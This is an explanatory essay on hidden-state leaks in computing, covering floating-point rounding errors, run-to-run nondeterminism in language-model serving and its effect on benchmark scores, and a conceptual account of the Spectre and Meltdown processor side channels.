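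The exact sum of the first two stored values is about 0.30000000000000001665. This is halfway between the last two values in the table, which are adjacent in the format, so it is rounded to the larger under the rule for halves. A test of whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 therefore fails, even though both appear as 0.3 when a program prints 15 digits. This fits the earlier definition of a leak, because two internal states share one visible state. Pocket calculators can have the same problem. Goldberg describes models that display 10 digits but compute with 13, and he warns that later results will seem unpredictable if they depend on the three hidden digits.

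Python, C# and some other languages also offer decimal numbers, which store 0.1 exactly and suit calculations with money. Decimal arithmetic is slower because few processors support it in hardware, and it still has to round one third.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping a sum can change its result. In ordinary algebra, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ and (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 both equal 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the first expression gives 0. The gap between floating-point numbers near 10¹⁶ is 2, so 10¹⁶ + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds down to 10¹⁶. The second expression gives 1 because its subtraction comes first and is exact. Every step in both calculations follows the floating-point standard, which covers single operations and does not guarantee that regrouping them will preserve the result.

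The third calculation is the smaller root of x² − 10⁸x + 1 = 0, which is almost exactly 10⁻⁸. The textbook formula is

x = (10⁸ − √(10¹⁶ − 4)) / 2.

The square root is about 10⁸ − 2 × 10⁻⁸. Floating-point numbers just below 10⁸ are about 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds the root to 10⁸ − 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, an error of only about 5 parts in 10¹⁷. Subtracting the rounded root from 10⁸ then gives 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Halving that gives 0.745 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 25% too small.

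Goldberg calls this catastrophic cancellation. The subtraction is itself exact, but it strips away the digits that were right and leaves the earlier rounding error as a large part of the answer. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by 10⁸ + √(10¹⁶ − 4) gives

x = 2 / (10⁸ + √(10¹⁶ − 4)),

which has no subtraction of nearly equal numbers outside the square root. The computer evaluates it correctly to about 16 digits. The two formulas are the same in algebra, so a programmer who knows only algebra has no reason to prefer the second.

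Errors like this can affect ordinary financial calculations. In another of Goldberg's examples, someone deposits $100 every day for a year at 6% annual interest, compounded daily. With 24 significant binary digits, the standard formula gives $37,615.45, which is $1.40 too much. Adding 1 to the daily interest rate, 0.0001643836, discards the rate's last digits, and raising the result to the 365th power magnifies the error. A rearranged formula gives a result within two cents of the correct amount.

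### Infinities, non-numbers and very small numbers

The largest finite 64-bit floating-point number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If a result is too big, or the calculation is 1/0, the processor returns infinity and carries on. For 0/0, the square root of −1 and other operations with no sensible answer, it returns a special value, NaN ("not a number"). In each case it also sets a warning flag, but most programs never read it.

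Goldberg argues that when a result is too big to represent, returning infinity is safer than returning the largest available number. For example, a program might compute √(x² + y²) for x = 3 × 10⁷⁰ and y = 4 × 10⁷⁰ on a decimal machine that can't go above 9.99 × 10⁹⁸. If the machine substitutes its largest number whenever a result is too big, the program prints 3.16 × 10⁴⁹ instead of the correct answer, 5 × 10⁷⁰. An answer of infinity would at least alert the user.

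Infinity can disappear during a calculation. If x is 10²⁰⁰, then x/(x² + 1) should be about 10⁻²⁰⁰, but the square overflows to infinity, and dividing x by infinity gives 0, which looks like any other result. NaN is harder to lose, since arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, but it doesn't follow the usual rules of comparison. It is not equal to anything, including itself, and a loop that should run until x reaches 100 will never end if x becomes NaN. According to *Numeric Errors*, Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow had a flaw in which an unchecked NaN could crash the program.

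The smallest ordinary positive double-precision number is 2⁻¹⁰²². Below that, the format drops the leading 1 and loses significant bits as numbers shrink toward 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, the smallest it can represent. These subnormal numbers ensure that x − y is zero only if x equals y. Programmers rely on this when they check that x and y differ before dividing by x − y. Goldberg calls subnormals the most controversial part of the IEEE 754 standard and thinks they probably delayed its approval. Many fast processors handled them in software, which could noticeably slow programs that produced them often.

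Subnormals can slow programs down, so Intel and others added a setting that replaces them with zero. Monniaux points out that this setting removes the guarantee that unequal numbers have a nonzero difference. If x = 2⁻¹⁰²² and y = 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁰²², then y − x is normally 2⁻¹⁰²³, but it is 0 with the setting on. A program that checks that x ≠ y before dividing by y − x will then divide by zero.

### One program, several answers

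The standard specifies the result of each operation, but the compiler decides which operations the processor performs and where it rounds. One of Monniaux's test programs squares 10³⁰⁸ and divides the result by 10³⁰⁸. On a 32-bit Intel system, the program printed 10³⁰⁸ when compiled with optimisation and infinity when compiled without it by the same compiler.

The cause was an older arithmetic unit called the x87, which held numbers in 80-bit registers, small storage locations inside the processor. The square, 10⁶¹⁶, fits in 80 bits. The optimised program kept it in a register, while the other saved it to memory in the 64-bit format, where it became infinity. In a similar program, adding a line that printed the square forced the processor to save it, and the final answer became infinity with or without optimisation. Adding logging to investigate a strange result could therefore make that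 result disappear. In another test, a program checked that a number was not zero, then immediately repeated the check. The first check succeeded and the second failed, although nothing in the source code had changed the number.

Monniaux also found a fault of this kind in code he had adapted from a real safety-critical system. The code brings any angle into the range from −180 to 180 degrees. It adds 180, divides by 360 and rounds down to get the number of full turns, then subtracts those turns from the angle. For the largest floating-point number below 180, the number of turns should be 0. Without optimisation, though, the sum rounded to exactly 360, so the code subtracted a full turn and returned an angle about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ below −180. A program that uses that angle to index a table starting at −180 may read whatever precedes the table in memory.

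Testers had tried angles at the boundary and slightly to either side, but not the adjacent floating-point number. Monniaux calculated that a controller handling 100,000 random angles per second would receive that number about once in 4,000 years. If 400,000 cars ran the controller continuously, one of them would receive it roughly every four days.

These results came from compilers released between 2003 and 2005. On 64-bit PCs, compilers normally use a newer arithmetic unit that rounds every result to 64 bits, so this problem has largely disappeared. One remaining problem comes from an instruction on many processors that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once. With three-digit decimals, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the machine rounds the product first and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The C standard allows compilers to use this instruction or not. In Monniaux's tests on the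 PowerPC, another type of processor, gcc used it only when optimisation was on.

Compilers can also regroup long sums so that the processor can do several additions at once. Since floating-point addition isn't associative, this may change the total, and on graphics processors such changes can alter a language model's output. The C standard forbids this regrouping, but Monniaux found that Intel's compiler did it by default, while gcc did it only when given an option such as `-funsafe-math-optimizations`.

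Regrouping can break programs written to control rounding. Kahan summation, for example, keeps a running total S and a correction C. To add a number x, it computes Y = x − C and T = S + Y, then sets C to (T − S) − Y and S to T. Suppose S is 10¹⁶, C is 0 and the next two numbers are both 1. The first addition rounds back to 10¹⁶, but C becomes −1. In the second addition, Y is therefore 2, and the total becomes 10¹⁶ + 2, which is correct. Ordinary addition would have lost both ones. In algebra (T − S) − Y is always zero, so a compiler that applies algebra deletes the correction. Goldberg considers it irresponsible for compiler writers to allow this.

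### What programmers know

In *Do Developers Understand IEEE Floating Point?*, Dinda and Hetland (2018) quizzed 199 people, mostly scientists, engineers and graduate students who wrote software for their work. Participants marked 15 statements about floating-point behaviour "true", "false" or "don't know". The average score was 8.5, while guessing every answer would give 7.5 on average. Dinda and Hetland concluded that developers did only slightly better than chance and were overconfident, since they answered "don't know" to only 2.3 questions on average.

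The comparison with chance understates how well the group did. Participants answered about 12.5 of the 15 questions and got 68% of those right, whereas guessing would give 50%. If they had guessed on the rest, their expected score would have been about 9.75. Still, almost a third of their definite answers were wrong.

They did best on the questions closest to the examples above. About 80% knew that (a + b) − a may differ from b, and 69% knew that addition isn't associative. They did worst on special values. Only 17% knew that a floating-point value may not equal itself, and 12% knew that 1/0 doesn't give NaN. Formal training in floating point raised scores by at most about one point. Experience with large programs helped more, but even people who had written more than a million lines of code got about four questions wrong.

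Dinda and Bernat (2021), in *Comparing the Understanding of IEEE Floating Point Between Scientific and Non-scientific Developers*, gave the same quiz to 352 people, more than half of them software engineers. This group did better, although fewer of them had any formal training.

| Average per person | Dinda and Hetland | Dinda and Bernat |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Wrong | 4.0 | 3.4 |
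| Don't know | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| No answer | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 68% | 75% |

The way the second group was recruited may explain part of the improvement. Its members answered an open call on programming news sites, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. Some found the quiz through an online discussion of the first paper, and that paper explains the quiz answers. Neither study measured how often these gaps in knowledge lead to wrong results in real programs.

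Both groups were more cautious about compilers. Of three true-or-false questions about optimisation, the first group answered "don't know" to an average of 2.2 and got only 0.2 wrong. People who know that they don't understand an option can leave it off or ask someone who does.

### Bounding the error

Most programmers don't need to understand rounding in detail if specialists can tell them how large the error might be. For floating-point arithmetic, specialists often can. Each basic operation has a known maximum error, so an analyst can work through a calculation and add up the worst cases. If a program adds n numbers one after another, the computed total differs from the exact one by at most about

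(n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

For a million numbers close to 1, the error bound is about 0.0001 on a total of about a million. Kahan summation reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the factor n − 1 becomes 2. For (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, the absolute values of the three numbers add up to about 2 × 10¹⁶, so the bound is about 4.4. The computed answer of 0 shows only that the true answer lies between about −4.4 and 4.4, so a user who knew the bound wouldn't rely on the computed answer.

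Such a bound limits the worst-case error, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Goldberg proves that a carefully arranged formula for the area of a triangle is never wrong by more than 11 times the maximum error of a single rounding. In his example, the error is 0.7 times the single-rounding maximum. He says that the main purpose of such bounds is to confirm that a formula has no serious numerical problem.

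Nobody can work out the error bound from the printed answer alone. A program that computes 1 − 1 also prints 0, and its answer is exact. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs to know the formula, the order of the operations, the approximate size of the numbers, and that the compiler won't rearrange the operations. In practice, a numerical library's developer does this analysis once, and thousands of programmers rely on it. This is practical because a proof about IEEE 754 arithmetic applies to every machine that follows the standard. The library's users still need to check that their inputs meet its conditions.

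In interval arithmetic, the computer calculates the bound. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up with two rounding modes that the standard provides. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 becomes the interval from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ + 2, and subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the right answer. For the quadratic equation, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0.745 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is wide enough for the user to see that the formula has failed without analyzing cancellation.

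Interval arithmetic often produces intervals too wide to be useful. If x lies between 1 and 2, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Goldberg suggests repeating the calculation with more digits until the interval is narrow enough, which takes more time. Libraries such as MPFR let users choose how many digits to use. MPFR also rounds sines, exponentials and similar functions correctly, which the original standard did not require.

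Automatic analysers can examine whole programs. One of them, ASTRÉE, calculates limits on every variable, allowing for rounding, and engineers have applied it to aircraft control software. Monniaux found the fault in the angle code because ASTRÉE could not confirm that the result stayed within range. He first tried to prove the code correct, and only then looked for an input that broke it. ASTRÉE can also raise false alarms, since the limits it calculates may be wider than the range of values a program actually reaches.

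All these guarantees depend on an accurate description of the compiler and the processor. Monniaux showed that several proof tools assumed an expression keeps the same value until the program changes one of its variables. Those tools would have accepted a proof that the second check for zero always succeeds, although it could fail on the x87. Some proofs about neural networks have the simpler flaw of ignoring rounding altogether.

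A bound on rounding error does not cover errors in the data. Goldberg recommends computing x² − y² as (x − y)(x + y), which is accurate if x and y are exact. But if they are measurements that agree in their first six digits, the subtraction cancels those digits and leaves mostly measurement error, however accurately the computer rounds.

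## Rounding differences that change what language models say

In most programs, a rounding error affects only the last few digits of a result. A language model uses arithmetic to choose words, so a rounding error can change a word and all the text that follows. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, even with all deliberate randomness turned off.

### From a busy server to a different word

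At each step, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the server normally picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the server always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no randomness, so users commonly expect the same prompt to produce the same text every time.

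Each score depends on many sums with thousands of terms. Servers group requests that arrive close together into a batch, because a GPU processes a batch much more efficiently than one request at a time. If the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can compute complete sums for part of it. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial totals. The batch size can therefore change the order of the additions, and floating-point addition can give different results in different orders.

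The differences are fairly large because language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1.0 then gives 1.0078. But adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0 after rounding, and so does adding 0.0027 to that. In the 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result, about 1.0043.

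A shift in the scores changes the text only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. The scores for the two words differed by about 0.125 in the first run and by almost nothing in the second. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step would be enough to cause this change for scores in that range.

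The model then chooses each later token based on its own earlier output, so the two texts continue from different beginnings. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests per second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most had almost no matching tokens before the next one.

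### Why the order changes

Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions changes because parallel threads finish at different times, and whichever finishes first adds its part first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, quotes this explanation and disputes it. Some GPU operations do work that way, but a language model generating text typically uses none of them. When the company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce the same answers. But the user doesn't know what other people are sending, and their requests determine the batch size.

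Later experiments support Thinking Machines Lab's claim. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that models on NVIDIA GPUs generated identical text under fixed conditions, but that adding other requests to the batch generally changed the results. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each piece of text through a model twice on its own, and the model's top choice never changed between runs. When they put the same text in a batch of 32, the top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps.

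This is a leak of value, because the answer depends on a batch that the user can't see.

### How often answers change

The 62 changes were only 0.19% of steps, and all of them occurred where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. But the chance of at least one change grows with the length of the text. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing a change, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Reasoning models are therefore especially likely to diverge, because they write out long workings before they answer.

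Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured how such changes affect test scores. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, using greedy decoding. Each model ran in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran the experiment in each of three formats, BF16, FP32 and FP16, the last of which is a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12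 configurations, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

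The 9.15-point figure is large partly because the test is small. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its BF16 answers diverged somewhere. Evidently, most of these divergences either did not change the final answer or cancelled out across the test. The models are also small and date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current leading models. However, the test of a 235-billion-parameter model shows that larger models can diverge too.

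Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities instead of the text. They ran prompts 50 times alongside randomly chosen others, using four models and four types of GPU, including one from Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. Softmax explains the pattern. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and rounding changes the difference between their scores by 0.1. The probabilities move by about 2.5 percentage points if each token had 50%, but by only about 0.1 points if one had 99%.

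The variation was much the same for all the models, including four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in how often their answers change mainly because some more often choose between nearly equally likely words or write longer texts. They suggest that a tester could estimate the effect from the probabilities in a single run.

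The studies found different effects of batch size. The variation in probabilities grew with batch size in Fu and colleagues' tests and shrank in Yuan and colleagues', while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift barely changed between batches of 2 and 64. One possible reason is that the order of additions also depends on the length of the text. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top scores at more than half of the steps, but a batch of 32 had no effect. With 512 tokens, none of these batch sizes had any effect, so someone who tested only that length would conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable.

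### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, so that the order of additions does not depend on the batch. A standard kernel might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the GPU is busier. The new kernel always uses parts of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

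Repeatability makes the server slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with a model of 8 billion parameters took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 after the engineers improved one kernel. Developers of the serving engine SGLang built a deterministic mode on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for this mode.

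Gond and colleagues point out that this slowdown affects every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch used the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then checks the ones that must be repeatable. It recomputes these a fixed number at a time, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the system keeps the recomputed one, discards everything after it and continues from there. With one deterministic request out of 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

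Another option is to compute in FP32, which makes rounding shifts far smaller. But according to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 and converts each part to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to choose tokens by wider margins. This reduced token changes by 35%, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

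Developers also want repeatability for training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and the training software adjusts the model according to how good the answers are. Generation and training often use different software, which computes slightly different probabilities for the same text. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through unless the researchers corrected for the mismatch. When both steps produced identical probabilities, training went smoothly without a correction.

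### Caches and types of GPU

Like batch size, caching is a hidden condition that can change a model's output. Servers keep the key-value cache from earlier requests so that a new request beginning with the same text doesn't need to process it again. This is meant only to save time, but processing part of a prompt can add numbers in a different order from processing all of it, which can change the rounding.

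*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this effect on a server that handled one request at a time, which ruled out batching as a cause. The model completed 80 tasks that each required several rounds of tool use. With cache reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token. With it on, answers from the cached and uncached paths diverged in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit model weights, and in 82.5% with weights compressed to about four bits each. The contents of the cache depend on what the server has done before and are not part of the request.

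A server needs more than batch-invariant kernels to be deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call serving deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random choices always receive identical scores, to the last bit, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, while varying the batches, the division of prompts into chunks and the use of caches. On a Llama model, most configurations passed every test. On Gemma 3, every configuration had mismatched scores in every category, although a mismatch doesn't necessarily change a word.

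Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they used a computer to prove much of its design correct. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of the other two engines. The researchers also caution that a deterministic engine can be wrong. An engine that gave every token a score of zero would meet their definition of deterministic, and so would one with a serving fault that lowered the quality of every answer in the same way.

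Vosti's guarantee doesn't extend to a different type of GPU, where the software may add numbers in another order and the circuits may round differently. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. In BF16, the text differed on at least one GPU for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the language model and test. LayerCast reduced this to about 0.5% or less.

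More precision alone can't reliably eliminate these differences, because some near-ties always remain. Cooper and colleagues found that the top two token scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of steps and within 0.001 at about one step in 10,000. Cutting the rounding error to a tenth therefore cuts the number of changed tokens to about a tenth. Their system, ReproFuse, uses FP32 and also fixes the order of additions in the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different texts, which they traced to a part of the calculation whose order they had not fixed.

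### What a published score depends on

A model's benchmark score can depend on the serving engine, the software that runs the model, although scores are usually reported as if the model alone determined them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the model weights, the GPU and greedy decoding the same and changed only the serving engine. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. Rounding explains only part of the difference, because engines also have different default rules for adjusting each candidate token's score before choosing one.

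Most gaps were much smaller, and in 19 of 20 comparisons the models stayed in the same order as with the reference software. The exception was a science test on which Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points with the reference software and trailed it by 0.5 with another engine. On a safety test, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safeguards varied by 8.9 points between engines. Pape and colleagues found that the 35,000 machine-learning publications they analysed rarely named the serving software, so a reader usually can't tell whether two published scores are comparable.

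Even careful testers can miss a hidden input. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on different GPUs, and up to 37.6% of the answers diverged for that reason alone. The difference disappeared when they used the same date in every prompt.

### Averaging the variation or removing it

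Testers can avoid much of this variation by sampling many answers at random and averaging the scores. Yuan and colleagues did this on AIME'24 in six configurations. For the model with the standard deviation of 9.15 points, averaging 16 sampled runs in BF16 reduced the standard deviation between configurations to 1.7 points. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so BF16 was no worse. Random sampling alone could account for differences of this size, since 64 independent attempts at each of 30 problems can give an average with a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points.

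Averaging over many tasks helps too. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, repeats the same tasks five times with ten model set-ups. Of 280 combinations of set-up and task, 49 switched between pass and fail at least once, but the average scores had a typical standard deviation of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rounding may also matter little compared with other sources of randomness. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 23 runs of one unchanged tool-use test scored between 57.9% and 76.8%. The variation came from the AI agent's random sampling and from the AI judge that marked its work. A deterministic server would not make a single run of such a test representative.

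Averages don't correct a consistent difference, such as one caused by an engine's default settings. They also don't help an investigator who needs to reproduce one particular answer, or a user who asks a question once and acts on the reply.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making identical outputs the goal. They regard a language model as a distribution over possible answers and want testers to measure that distribution. They think the meaning of each kind of answer and how often it occurs should stay stable. They also argue that testing one fixed answer per prompt makes models look safer than they are. If a prompt leads to a dangerous answer once in 1,000 samples, a test with greedy decoding will probably miss it.

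This argument is strong against relying on greedy decoding but much weaker against deterministic servers. Qin and colleagues' definition allows random sampling as long as the random choices start from a recorded state, and SGLang's deterministic mode already lets users set a seed, a number that fixes those choices. A tester could collect 1,000 varied answers, each with its own seed, and later regenerate any dangerous one exactly.

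## Spectre, Meltdown and the state that processors hide

A processor can compute every result correctly and still leak secrets. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that researchers made public in January 2018, let a program obtain data that should be inaccessible to it under the processor's specification. Both exploit work that the processor starts, then abandons and is supposed to erase. Spectre affected nearly every fast processor then in use.

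### Two descriptions of one processor

An instruction set architecture (ISA) specifies a processor's instructions and the state visible to programs. The visible state is mainly memory, a few dozen registers and a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The ISA defines how each instruction changes this state. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers in a third and moves the counter forward. A programmer can therefore predict a program's results by imagining a machine that carries out one instruction at a time, in order.

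The microarchitecture is the internal design of a particular processor. Intel and AMD sell chips with different microarchitectures that run the same programs, because both follow the x86 ISA. A fast processor works on many instructions at once and starts each one as soon as its inputs are ready, often out of order. It also has state that the ISA leaves out, such as the contents of its caches and its records of what earlier instructions did. Because the ISA leaves these out, engineers can redesign a cache without breaking anyone's software, which is the advantage Parnas wanted from hidden implementations.

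### Running ahead on a guess

Programs constantly choose between paths. A shop's program might apply a discount if an order exceeds $100. If the order total is not in the cache, the processor may need 200 cycles to fetch it from main memory, and until then it cannot determine which path to take. In speculative execution, the processor saves its registers, predicts the path from past behaviour and starts executing it. When the total arrives, the processor keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise it restores the saved registers and takes the other path.

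Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spectre Attacks* that a wrong guess takes about as long as waiting would have. If the processor guesses right 95% of the time, the average delay in this example falls from 200 cycles to about 10. Restoring the registers also removes any trace of the wrong path from the visible state, so the results stay correct. According to Kocher and colleagues, people had therefore assumed that wrong guesses didn't matter for security.

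But the processor does not restore the cache. Any line that the abandoned instructions fetched from main memory stays there, and if a secret value determined which line they fetched, the cache now contains a trace of that value. A program can detect the trace by timing its own reads, because reading from the cache is much faster than reading from main memory.

An archive could leak in the same way. Suppose a visitor asks for whichever public file a sealed letter names. To save time, the clerk opens the letter and brings the file to the desk before checking whether the visitor is allowed to know what the letter says. The visitor isn't, so the clerk reseals the letter and hands over nothing, but the file stays on the desk. If the visitor then asks for several public files and one arrives in seconds instead of minutes, the visitor knows the letter named that file.

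### Spectre and Meltdown

Meltdown exposed the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles data for every program and user on a machine, including passwords. Before 2018, operating systems commonly kept the kernel's memory in each program's map of addresses but marked it as forbidden. Under the ISA, a program that tries to read this memory gets an error and no data. On the affected processors, mainly Intel's, the program did get the error, but the processor had already fetched the data and let the next few instructions use it before the error took effect. The processor then discarded the results of those instructions but left their traces in the cache.

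Spectre does not require a permission check to fail. The victim is a program that may read its own secrets but would never reveal them if it ran as written. Suppose the program looks up items in a list of 100 and first checks that the requested position is no higher than 100. Under the ISA, a request for item 5,000 never reaches the lookup. But if earlier requests all passed the check, the processor may predict that this one will too, and briefly look up item 5,000 in whatever memory lies beyond the list. An attacker who can influence the processor's predictions can cause such mistakes deliberately.

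A second form, Spectre v2, exploits jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. The processor predicts the destination, and a wrong prediction can make the victim program briefly run code that it would not have run at that point. Most of the newer attacks described below are of this kind.

The two families needed different repairs. Operating-system developers could deal with Meltdown through a repair known as KAISER, which removed nearly all of the kernel's memory from each program's address map so that the processor could not fetch it early. Kocher and colleagues note that KAISER does not protect against Spectre, which uses memory that the victim is allowed to read. Customers could not avoid Spectre by changing supplier either. The researchers confirmed that it worked on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen and on several Arm-based phone processors from Samsung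 and Qualcomm.

Spectre also exposed data that earlier attacks could not reach. Researchers had used timing to extract secrets since the 1990s, but only from calculations that a program actually performed. Programmers could respond by rewriting the few routines that handled cryptographic keys so that their timing didn't depend on the key. Spectre puts a password in memory at risk even if the program isn't using it.

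### A processor can be correct and still leak

McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, argue that these leaks are not bugs in the usual sense. They worked at Google on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Their model resembles Lampson's, with a function R that maps the processor's hidden states to the visible states of the ISA. To count as correct, a processor must reach a hidden state that R maps to the visible state the ISA requires, but it can take any amount of time and end up in any of the matching hidden states.

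Suppose a program receives a single bit, 0 or 1, and behaves slightly differently in each case. It then erases every visible sign of the bit, so that it always finishes in the same visible state, φ. The hidden state may still depend on the bit. Call the two possibilities μ₀ and μ₁, and suppose they differ only in whether a certain line is in the cache. Then

R(μ₀) = R(μ₁) = φ.

The abstraction holds as long as a second program can use only the visible state. A correct processor gives that program the same results from μ₀ as from μ₁, so the program can't recover the bit.

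Programs can use a clock to detect state that the instruction set architecture (ISA) hides. The clock counts the processor's internal steps, and an instruction copies the count into a register that programs can read. Suppose one program leaves the processor in hidden state μ₀ or μ₁, depending on a secret bit. If a second program runs faster from μ₁ than from μ₀, two clock readings reveal the bit. The processor has not malfunctioned, and its designers could have proved it correct beforehand. The ISA describes both cases identically, so it can't be used to determine whether another program can learn the bit.

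### Why coarser clocks don't close the leak

One response is to make clocks less precise, which browser makers did early because it was easy and slowed attackers down. In an example from McIlroy and colleagues, a processor running at 3 billion cycles per second takes 3 cycles to read data from its fastest cache and 12 to read it from the next one. The difference is 3 nanoseconds, far too short to measure with the clocks that most programming languages provide, whose resolution is typically 1,000 nanoseconds.

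If a program can repeat a small timing difference enough times, however, the total becomes large enough for a coarse clock to register. McIlroy and colleagues show that in their model this works with any clock that keeps reasonably steady time. A coarser clock reduces the number of bits that leak per second, but never to zero. Programs can also find other clocks, such as a precise one built from memory that several parts of the program share. Chrome's developers disabled shared memory in 2018 for this reason.

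A later experiment showed that denying programs a precise clock can greatly slow a leak without stopping it. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on Cloudflare's machines, prevents programs from creating a precise local clock. *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation* describes how researchers still extracted secrets there, at 2 bits per minute, by using a time server elsewhere. At that rate, copying a page of 3,000 characters would take more than eight days.

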